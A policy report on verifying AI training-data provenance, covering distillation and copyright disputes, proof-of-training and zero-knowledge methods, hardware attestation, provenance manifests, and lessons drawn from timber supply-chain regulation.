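| Newspaper: Developer B's student learned from the archive | Two transformations leave little trace | The student may have learned only facts |
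| Developer A: Developer B distilled the teacher | Resellers can hide who bought the answers | The answers may have no copyright, and Developer B may never have accepted the terms |
| Patient: the student learned from an article about my diagnosis | The same facts may appear elsewhere | The student may be anonymous |

Better tests and records can help with the middle column, but only legislators or courts can change the last column. In the EU, the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. If Developer A had a valid subscription and the newspaper hadn't reserved its rights, complete paraphrasing logs might only confirm that the copying was allowed. If Developer A got past the paywall unlawfully, the newspaper could win its case with the same logs.

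Courts have also disagreed about whether a trained model can be an unlawful copy. In November 2025, an English court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights didn't store the works it had trained on. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. Developer B's student model would probably not count as an unlawful copy under either approach unless it could reproduce the newspaper's wording.

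## Training records that an outsider can check

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for what is in its training data, whether it discloses this voluntarily or because a law requires it. Researchers have been working on ways for a developer to prove that the data it declares produced the model it released. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) defined this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call a solution a proof of training data, a procedure that an honest developer passes and a developer who lies about its data almost always fails.

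### From a dataset to a set of weights

The developer first has to commit to a dataset so that it can't later claim to have used a different one. It hashes every document, then keeps hashing the results together in pairs until a single hash is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last hash its root. If the developer publishes the root before training, any later change to the dataset, even to a comma, produces a root that doesn't match the published one. To show later that one document was in a dataset of a million, the developer reveals the document and about 20 hashes.

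The root shows that the dataset existed, not that anyone trained on it. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer give the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The verifier then makes three checks:

1. The developer must have calculated its random seed from the hashes of all the documents. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one document changes the whole order. This stops a developer from designing a false dataset afterwards that happens to lead to the finished weights.
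2. The verifier picks a few segments of the run, retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved weights. Identical runs differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint predicts the data it has just trained on unusually well.

The third check uses a simple measure:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the passage

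Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a passage from the training data used between them falls from 3.1 to 2.9. Memorisation, the gap between the two losses, rises from 0.1 to 0.3. This rise would probably not appear if the developer had invented the second checkpoint or trained it on something else.

This check takes little compute because it needs only the model's predictions. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any retraining of segments. Choi and colleagues tested them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and found the same memorisation effect in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The checks detected transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts that listed more data than the developer had used.

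Undeclared data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test passages it doesn't know about. When the team secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining that segment confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments could still go undetected, and the team acknowledges that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance. The verifier has to see the developer's data, weights and code.

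Kuditipudi and colleagues' palimpsest test can check a declared training order without any checkpoints, but it too can only confirm data the developer declared.

### Logging every update

The checkpoints in the GPT-2 experiment were 1,000 weight updates apart. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that instead signs a log entry for every update. Each entry contains a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The software also replays a random 1% of updates to check that the logged data produced the logged change. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the software made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. These figures come from a speed test on 100 million tokens, not a full pretraining run.

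The log reliably exposed added text that the 2023 memorisation test missed, but the team spread the additions evenly through training, and a developer might concentrate them in fewer updates. If the software replays each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of missing all n falsified updates is 0.99ⁿ. Suppose the newspaper's archive contains 200,000 articles of 600 tokens each, or 120 million tokens. At about half a million tokens per update, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the archive would fill 240 updates and go undetected 9% of the time. At 4 million tokens per update, it would fill only 30 updates and go undetected 74% of the time. Replaying 10% of updates would reduce that to 4%, but the replay would take about ten times as much computation.

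The replays also happen on the developer's own machines. The fast version of the system assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate an obfuscated program it relies on, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled security engineers.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to keep fewer checkpoints, which take up a lot of space. After each epoch, or pass through the data, the developer publishes the Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will check. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. Pretraining often makes only about one pass, so a large developer would have to do this more than once per epoch to save much space.

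### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The developer writes the calculation as a huge set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the values were wrong. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the resources these proofs require. Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is very slow.

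The largest models with proofs of training steps have 13 billion parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a developer calculated LoRA fine-tuning updates correctly from specified data. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, or about two to four days for 10,000 steps. Both methods leave most of the model's weights fixed, so neither proves anything about the data used to train the base model.

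Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving every training step of a large language model impractical with current techniques. Their system, *zkLLMPoT*, instead proves the finished model's loss on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show which data produced the model, but the newspaper could use it to get trustworthy scores for a membership test without seeing the weights. The test would still be just as vulnerable to paraphrase.

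In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a way to verify the pretraining of a model with 405 billion parameters. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and a device on the network would independently hash the traffic between machines, which would make it much harder to invent records of a run that never happened. An auditor would then demand proofs for random steps. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, whereas an earlier estimate for existing methods was about 500,000-fold. Nobody has built the system, and they expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. They consider the riskiest step to be proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight.

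*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training generally reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The proposed 405-billion-parameter design would keep the procedure private.

### Hardware that signs for the result

Some processors have a protected mode meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it. The processor measures the software it loads and signs a statement of what ran, which is called attestation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this to sign hashes of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model together. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most 2.3% longer than in protected mode without PAL\*M. Training the small GPT-2 model took 5.6% longer when the data was on disk, because the system hashed each record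 as it was read.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that protected mode slowed training by 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, with models of about 41 to 43 billion parameters. They didn't test whether the protection works. *PAL\*M* assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. That is less safe to assume of a developer with its own data centre than of a customer renting someone else's machines.

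| Method | Largest model | Added cost | What an outsider must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and memorisation checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3%, plus retraining | That the sampled segments are enough |
| Log of every update (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Software on the developer's machines |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the original step | The cryptography |
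| Attested fine-tuning (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | 8 billion | Up to 2.3%, plus protected mode | The chip makers, and no physical tampering |
| Protected mode alone (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% | The same, but with no record of the data |
| Zero-knowledge pretraining (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion, design only | Estimated 2–10% | The cryptography and the network device |

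### Does the computation match the declared data?

A verifier can also compare the amount of computation with the amount of data. With the usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion declared training tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a meter shows that the developer used 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The extra 1.2 × 10²⁴ could have trained the model on another 2 trillion tokens, or the developer might have used them for failed runs, experiments or synthetic data. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the same model could have generated about 6 trillion tokens instead. The gap gives a regulator a reason to ask for the logs of the other work.

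This check can't detect something as small as the archive. Training on its 120 million tokens would take 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.001% of the declared run, which is far smaller than any realistic error in the meter or the formula. The total would also match if the developer replaced an equal amount of declared text with the archive. Paraphrasing would add little computation too, since a model with 1 billion parameters could read and rewrite all 10 trillion tokens using less than 1% as much computation as the training run.

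Someone also has to measure how much computation a developer uses. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and re-running random samples of the work on isolated machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would include a running count of operations in their proofs, so that a developer couldn't exceed a declared limit unnoticed.

### What a perfect proof leaves out

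If Developer A passes all of these checks, the regulator knows that a particular set of paraphrases, and nothing else, produced the teacher, but not what text was paraphrased. Liu and Sharma's log lets an outsider check whether a piece of text was in the training data, but if the newspaper searches for its sentence about the Marlow Street bridge, it will correctly find that the sentence wasn't there. A proof from Developer B wouldn't identify the original text either.

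The proof would still help. If a court wanted to compare the paraphrases with the archive, as in the Ross case, Developer A couldn't substitute a different set. But a paraphrase of a routine report might match reports in several newspapers equally well, so the regulator needs records from the step before training to identify the source.

### Manifests and provenance standards

A manifest lists the files in a dataset, with a hash and description of each. The company signs it digitally so that others can confirm who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. The descriptions may still be false, but the signature makes false ones easier to trace to the company.

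Several organisations have proposed what the description should contain. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards*, which companies developed together, has eight fields: source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. Developer A could name the paraphrasing model under generation method and the archive under source or lineage, but prompts have no separate field. The standards body OASIS says it is turning this work into a formal specification, through a committee with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. It published a draft for comment in May 2026, announced in *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). Even with corporate support for a standard, AI developers may not publish these records for their training sets.

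The UK Data Service, a research archive, uses its *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* to ask depositors to cite any real datasets they used as inputs and any existing models that informed the process.

These descriptions apply to whole datasets, so one might be as general as "news articles, rewritten by a language model." Tracing a paraphrase to its source article requires a record for each text. Nakrani, a practitioner writing on a personal website, suggests a minimum record that includes the generating model and its version, a hash of the prompt, the prompt template, the real data that seeded the text, the sampling settings and any later edits. This covers most of what an investigator would need.

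### Checking the generation step

With such records, an auditor could pick 500 paraphrases at random, ask for the source text and prompt behind each, and run the paraphrasing model again. If the settings and random seed are the same and the hardware behaves identically, the new output should match the original word for word. If 1% of the paraphrases have a false source text on record, a sample of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need the same version of the model, though, and a commercial provider may have withdrawn it.

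Attestation could avoid the need to run the model again. *PAL\*M* can sign a statement that links a prompt, a model and its answer, which slowed sessions of 50 questions by 4% to 13%. Zero-knowledge proofs are also becoming practical for small jobs. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports generating proofs at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU. At that speed, one GPU would take 26 days to prove 120 million tokens of paraphrases and about 3,900 years to prove the roughly 6.5 trillion rephrased tokens in Arcee's Trinity data.

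If Developer A paid another company to run the paraphrasing model, checking the invoices takes less work. Suppose Developer A declares 120 million tokens of public notices as its source texts, but the invoices show 240 million input tokens. It may have rewritten every notice twice or rewritten the archive as well. The number of paraphrases per notice would help show which. Invoices are harder to falsify than internal records because the provider has a copy, but there won't be any if Developer A ran an open model on its own machines.

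Storage requirements are small. If each rephrased text in the Trinity data were 1,000 tokens long and needed a 200-byte record, the records would total 1.3 terabytes. Keeping source texts of the same total length would take about 26 terabytes, at roughly four bytes per token. By comparison, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design needs 81 terabytes to store the weights from just 100 training steps.

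Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle. Prompts and choices of source material can be valuable to competitors, and source texts may contain personal data that the developer would otherwise have deleted. Keeping unlawfully obtained texts could also create legal risk, as Anthropic found with its library of pirated books. A developer could keep only hashes of the source texts. The newspaper could then hash its own articles and look for matches without seeing anyone else's. But a small change in formatting would prevent a match, so both sides would need to clean the text in the same way or hash short overlapping passages. Anyone who could guess the wording of a medical record could also check the guess against the hashes, so an independent auditor should probably hold them and answer queries.

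Even complete records of the paraphrasing can start too late to show where the text came from. Developer A could secretly paraphrase the newspaper's archive, declare the result as original text from a contractor, and then keep complete records while paraphrasing it again. The auditor would have to ask how the contractor got the text and look for evidence that Developer A doesn't control, such as a licence, a payment or the newspaper's server logs.

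## Which timber lessons transfer to training data

Timber regulators have long dealt with records that are complete but false. Seven practices from that trade might help with training data. Researchers have already compared AI with other supply chains. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) examines more than a dozen enacted and pending due-diligence laws and concludes that some apply to AI companies, though many focus on physical goods. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) considers how audits and certification from other industries could apply to AI, building partly on a 2022 paper by Matus and Veale about sustainability standards. The non-profit Partnership on AI argues that AI companies can learn from how the garment and mineral trades handled similar problems.

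These comparisons mostly concern workers and the environment, not where a text came from. The comparison with timber below is original to this report, so its conclusions are more tentative than the findings it draws on.

### How data differs from wood

A sheet of veneer is still part of the tree, so a laboratory can measure what the soil and rain left in it, whereas a paraphrase contains no part of the original article. Making veneer also uses up the log, but Developer A keeps the whole archive and can paraphrase it again.

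Unlike a piece of wood, which grew in one place, a model has millions of sources. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) used published documents to trace the ancestry of 15 model families by hand. It found 681 components for one family, OLMo 3 from the American non-profit Ai2, including 270 whole datasets as well as models and benchmarks.

Anyone who buys a plywood panel can cut off a corner and send it to a laboratory. But the developer of a model with private weights can refuse to reveal token probabilities, and can change or withdraw the model. Models with public weights are closer to timber, because anyone can download a copy and keep testing it.

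Timber laws can also rely on the harvesting rules of the country where the tree grew, but there is much less agreement about which training is lawful. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that on 1 September the US Justice Department argued in the *New York Times* case that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, American security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' answers. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Klaassen suggests, because the agencies also alleged that the companies had evaded access controls. But a regulator still couldn't use "lawfully trained" as a simple test. *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, notes that a developer's admission that its model ingested a work doesn't by itself establish infringement.

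The EU's Deforestation Regulation partly avoids this kind of problem by adding a factual test of whether anyone cleared the land after 2020. A data law could similarly test whether a developer got past a paywall or ignored a publisher's opt-out, without waiting for courts to settle fair use.

### Testing a declared origin

A laboratory can reject a declared origin without knowing the true one, as it did for 24 of the 52 birch samples from the British market. Testing one declared origin also produces fewer false positives than searching many possible sources. At a 1% false positive rate, an examiner who tests one false lead has a 1% chance of a false match, while one who searches 1,000 innocent sources will get about ten false matches.

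For data, an examiner could test what a developer declares about a particular training text. If Developer A says a paraphrase came from the council's notice, a detail found only in the newspaper's report would count against that claim. The paraphrasing model might have added one such detail by mistake, but it is very unlikely to have added hundreds that all match the archive.

This approach works less well on a finished model because a model can learn from several sources. Wood that grew in Russia can't have grown in Latvia, but a model that learned from the council's notices might have learned from the archive too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking that a developer used the data it disclosed from checking that it disclosed all the data it used. According to the paper, the second is very difficult unless the examiner already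 knows which texts to look for.

A regulator should therefore ask for the source of each text or small dataset, because an examiner can contradict each claim separately. Some broad declarations can also be tested. If Developer B says it used no other company's model, a test that identifies Developer A's model as the teacher is evidence against that claim.

### Building reference collections early

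Origin tests on wood depend on samples collected beforehand, and many species still lack them. The equivalent for distillation is a collection of possible teachers' answers and possible students' earlier checkpoints. It should also include students with known teachers and models trained without a teacher, because examiners need both to set thresholds and measure false positives.

Such a collection would be much cheaper than one for wood. Developer A could deposit its teacher's answers to 10,000 questions, which would take up 40 megabytes at 1,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token. A checkpoint of a student with 8 billion parameters would take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The depository should keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a student to answer them differently.

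Collecting model outputs is more urgent than collecting wood samples. Researchers can often return to a forest after a dispute begins, but outsiders can no longer query a model once its provider withdraws it.

The collection could start with a few model families. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built an AI system that traces models' ancestry through public documents, and applied it to four well-documented releases. In the resulting network, Qwen models had directly shaped 167 later models and datasets, Llama models 157, DeepSeek models 81 and GPT-4 models 65. But these are teachers that developers disclosed, and a developer with something to hide might have used others.

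This practice transfers well to identifying a teacher model. It is of little help to the newspaper, which already has its own articles and mainly lacks fair comparison texts.

### Placing the duty on the first seller

EU timber law gives the main duty to whichever company first places the wood on the EU market, wherever factories processed it. A data law could give a similar duty to whoever first offers a model there. Developer B would then have to investigate its student model's sources even if it had trained the model abroad.

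Many developers would have to learn more about their own models first. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", meaning that companies can see little of the supply chain beyond their contractual partners. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that 75% to 82% of each release's verified dependencies came from outside the developer's organisation. The developers didn't know about some of them. According to the main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research model, OpenAI models generated its training data. But the appendix mentions another dataset, and the code that produced it used Anthropic's Claude by default.

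The duty also needs a stopping point. Timber companies can stop at the plot where the tree grew, but data can loop, because developers train models on earlier versions' answers. Hong and colleagues stopped whenever they reached a website, a commercial AI service, another large model or an unknown source, and some chains still had nine steps. They stopped at other large models partly because each could have its own map, which later maps could link to.

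Timber law lets a furniture maker keep the importer's reference number instead of repeating the importer's checks. Similarly, Developer B could cite a statement filed for Developer A's teacher model and investigate only the data it added. This would work only if Developer A had to file a statement covering both the paraphrases and the texts it paraphrased. Hong and colleagues also want disclosure rules to cover upstream sources.

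Under the European Union's amended timber rules, an importer who learns that its wood may be illegal must immediately tell the authorities and its customers. Developer A could have a similar duty to tell Developer B if Developer A found out that someone had obtained the archive unlawfully. While a shop can stop selling the affected cabinets, Developer B might have to retrain its student model to remove whatever the model learned from the archive.

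### Keeping out material of unknown origin

The Deforestation Regulation bars a mill from mixing known wood with wood of unknown origin. An equivalent ban for data would probably rule out almost every large model. Hong and colleagues found sources of unknown origin in 14 of the 15 model families, including some that their developers described as fully open.

Even a developer that tries to keep one source out can fail. Ai2 wanted to avoid using Llama models for OLMo 3 because of their licence. Adhikesaven and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Ai2, report that Ai2 recreated three kinds of training data with Qwen models instead and removed samples that involved Llama from another dataset. But Hong and colleagues found that OLMo 3's fine-tuning data included prompts from OpenThoughts3. Some of those prompts came from Big-Math, whose creators had used Llama to rewrite them.

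It can also be unclear what counts as mixing. Another open model, SmolLM3, was trained on mathematical web pages chosen by a filter. The filter had learned from Llama's ratings of other pages, so Llama affected which pages SmolLM3 was trained on without writing any of them. Llama's licence restricts using its outputs to improve other models, and Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether that restriction covers this use.

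The risk of including an unlawful source grows with the number of sources, as it does with plots of land. If each source independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unlawful, a dataset with 10,000 sources will almost certainly contain at least one. A ban on unknown sources is therefore more realistic for a small fine-tuning set than for pretraining data from across the web.

Mass balance, which lets a factory sell part of its output as certified without separating the wood, doesn't transfer either. If 60% of a model's training text is licensed, it makes no sense to call 60% of its answers licensed. The Accountability Framework initiative's *Uses of Certification in Responsible Sourcing* (2025) distinguishes schemes that physically separate certified material from schemes that don't. Training is like the second kind, since it doesn't keep the influence of different texts separate.

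A narrower rule may work. UNTP, a UN protocol for supply-chain transparency, describes "controlled" mass balance, in which a company excludes anything that fails minimum requirements and tracks the rest by volume. A data regulator could similarly ban texts from known pirate libraries and require developers to report how much of the rest has an unknown source. For synthetic data, it could require developers to name the generating model, since they or their supplier chose it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to check that model's licence as carefully as the licence of any human text the synthetic data replaces.

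### Reconciling quantities

Volume reconciliation works for wood because a log produces only so much plywood, but text has no such limit. PleIAs expanded a collection of 80 million tokens about a thousandfold, so Developer A could claim that a few public notices had produced almost any amount of training data. Traders who each claim to have bought the whole of one harvest also can't all be telling the truth, but many developers can honestly use the same dataset.

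An examiner might still realize that 50 notices couldn't contain all the facts in 200,000 paraphrases, but would have to read the texts to do so, not just add up their length.

Quantities are more useful where a company sells its model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be more than 16 billion tokens. A regulator could compare that total with the amounts and sources of synthetic data the three companies declared.

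Suppose Developer A's invoices show 900,000 answers sold to Developer B, but Developer B's training files contain only 300,000. Developer B might have used the other 600,000 to evaluate its model or discarded them as low-quality. The gap is still a reason to ask what happened to them, and Developer B can't remove it by altering only its own records.

### Screening before investigating

Microscopy costs much less than isotope testing, so an inspector can use it to decide which wood needs the more expensive test. Similarly, a data regulator could screen models by their written answers, then inspect the records of developers whose models look suspicious.

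This makes weak tests more useful. The earlier hypothetical test would flag 22 of 100 developers, and only three of those 22 had used the archive. Suppose investigators then inspect the records of all 22, and the inspection catches 90% of the guilty and wrongly implicates 1% of the innocent. On average, they would correctly identify 2.7 developers and wrongly implicate 0.2, so about 93% of their findings would be right. They would also avoid inspecting the other 78 developers.

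However, they would never inspect two of the five developers who used the archive. Developers who paraphrased or distilled it would be the most likely to escape inspection. Li and colleagues warn that a distilled image model may "appear clean" even though its teacher trained on disputed data. A regulator should therefore also inspect some developers at random, and shouldn't treat a negative screening result as clearance.

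Cost is less of an obstacle to testing models than to testing wood. Isotope tests on every layer of a plywood panel would cost far more than the panel. One test of a model version benefits everyone who uses it, which can be millions of people.

### Using insiders and trade records

Undercover recordings, leaked files and customs data did more than laboratory tests to expose the Russian plywood trade. Internal records and testimony were similarly important in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Shen and colleagues think checks on developers' disclosures may have to start with complaints from data workers or vendors who know the disclosures are wrong. In the running case, the person who complains could be the engineer who wrote the paraphrasing prompts, so protecting whistleblowers might help the newspaper more than a slightly better membership test.

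AI can also help investigators use public records. Adhikesaven and colleagues first tried to trace a model's sources by hand, but many hours of expert work still left large gaps. Their AI system found 1,060 verified dependencies across the four releases, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose AI they tried. Another AI model verified these by checking the cited evidence, so some errors may remain. The system can find only what developers have disclosed somewhere.

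Fewer independent records exist for data than for wood. Customs officers don't record a dataset when it crosses a border, so investigators have no equivalent of the Turkish figures that let Earthsight match a company's imports with its exports. If Developer A ran an open model on its own computers, only a few of its employees might know about the archive.

### Which records would solve the running case

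No current law requires all the records below. Together, they would let an investigator trace the archive from the newspaper's website to Developer B's student model.

| Step | Record | Who would keep it | Who would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A gets the archive | Server logs, licence and payments | Newspaper and Developer A | Court or privacy authority |
| A model paraphrases the articles | Hashes of each source text, the prompt and the model version | Developer A | Independent auditor |
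| Developer A trains the teacher | Hash of the training set and a training log | Developer A | Independent auditor |
| Developer A releases the teacher | Statement of sources, with a reference number | AI regulator | Developer B |
| Developer A releases the teacher | Answers to secret questions | Independent depository | Examiner |
| Developer B buys answers | Invoices and query logs | Developer A and any reseller | Court or security agency |
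| Developer B releases the student | Teacher's reference number, purchased answers and an earlier checkpoint | Developer B | AI regulator and examiner |

The newspaper could complain to the AI regulator about the student. The regulator would use the reference number to find Developer A's statement, then have the auditor compare hashes of the newspaper's articles with hashes of the source texts. A match would show that the archive was upstream. A court would then decide whether Developer A had copied the articles lawfully. If the patient named in an article complained instead, the privacy authority could use the same records, but it would also need to test whether the student reveals the diagnosis.

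If Developer A left the archive out of its records, the auditor could rerun a sample of the paraphrases and look for details missing from their declared sources. The newspaper's server logs might also show who downloaded the articles. If Developer A invented a convincing set of false sources and no insider came forward, these checks could still fail. But Developer A would have filed a false statement, which could be easier to punish later than disputed copying.

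EU timber importers must keep their due diligence statements for five years. Training data records also need to be kept, and a similar period would probably suit models that remain in use or become teachers for other models.

### The argument that policing distillation is futile

Some people see little point in trying to stop distillation. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said "I would do nothing" about Chinese companies' distillation and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

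A regulator probably couldn't follow a long chain. Developer B could buy answers through resellers, use them to train an intermediate model, and train its student on that model's answers. Jang and colleagues found that 200 answers from a second teacher were enough to hide the first teacher from their test. If Developer B ran the intermediate model on its own computers, no outside company would have a record of that step. Developer B could also delete the intermediate model afterwards.

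Developers can also train on another model's answers by accident. Hong and colleagues report that Anthropic scraped web pages containing Claude 3's answers and trained Claude 4 on them, and that Claude 4 then reproduced some of Claude 3's false statements. As model-written text spreads online, similarity between two models becomes weaker evidence that one developer deliberately copied the other.

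Good record-keeping at each step may not be enough either. If each record has an independent 90% chance of being complete and true, an investigator has an 81% chance of following two steps but only a 39% chance of following nine.

These arguments are strongest for a foreign developer that distils in secret and releases its weights publicly. Nobody can recall every copy of a model the way customs officers can seize plywood. Timber enforcement also suggests that pressure in one country can push the trade elsewhere. When Poland got better at recognising Russian plywood, illegal imports moved to Spain and Portugal, and model weights are far easier to move than plywood.

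They are weaker for a company that wants to sell to businesses in a regulated market. The regulator could penalise Developer B for having no credible record of its teacher model without reconstructing the whole chain, just as timber authorities can penalise an importer for poor due diligence without proving illegal logging. Developer B could lie, but its story would have to stay consistent with its invoices, what its staff say and any test of the student model.

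Anthropic's figures suggest that bulk collection is also hard to hide from the provider, though they come from the accuser and don't show how much distillation the company missed. Closing accounts can still make distillation slower and more expensive. Hansen supports sanctions partly for this reason, arguing that they would give the United States time to develop its models safely. A regulator could cause that kind of delay without tracing every chain, though it's unclear how long the delay would last.

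Distillation is often legitimate, though. A rule requiring developers to name their teacher models would affect honest and dishonest developers alike, so the burden on honest ones matters.

### Small developers and open models

Tracing sources could be a heavy burden for a small company. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that complete records are especially hard to assemble for models built from scraped data or changed over time, because some sources lack clear origins or licences. Brookings objected that AB 412, a California bill on AI and copyright, would impose onerous requirements on developers inside and outside the state. *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026) lists legal costs, trade secrets and privacy among the obstacles to disclosing training data.

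Disclosure rules could also penalise openness. OLMo 3 has the largest map in Hong and colleagues' collection, while closed models have much smaller ones because their developers disclose less. If a regulator punished every known gap, OLMo 3's developer, Ai2, would be punished far more than a company that published almost nothing. The rules should therefore treat a missing statement as worse than a detailed one with acknowledged gaps.

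Timber law offers some ways to reduce the compliance burden. A small forest owner in a low-risk country can file a single simplified declaration, or none if an official database already contains the information. An open developer's published documentation could likewise count as its statement. Someone who fine-tunes a documented model could cite that model's reference number instead of investigating it again.

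Developer B's basic records would be small. It would know who sold it the answers, even if it couldn't know which texts the teacher model was trained on. Developer A, which chose the texts and the paraphrasing model, would do most of the upstream work.

A complete exemption for small developers would be easy to abuse. A large company could have a small affiliate distil a restricted model, then train on the affiliate's model and cite it as the source. Exporters of Russian plywood used Kazakhstan in much the same way. Small developers should still have to name their direct teacher and keep its answers, even if they don't have to trace the data further back.

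The EU's timber duties apply only to commercial activity, and a data law could likewise exempt people who share models as a hobby. It should still cover a large company that gives away a model's weights, because other developers may use that model as a teacher.
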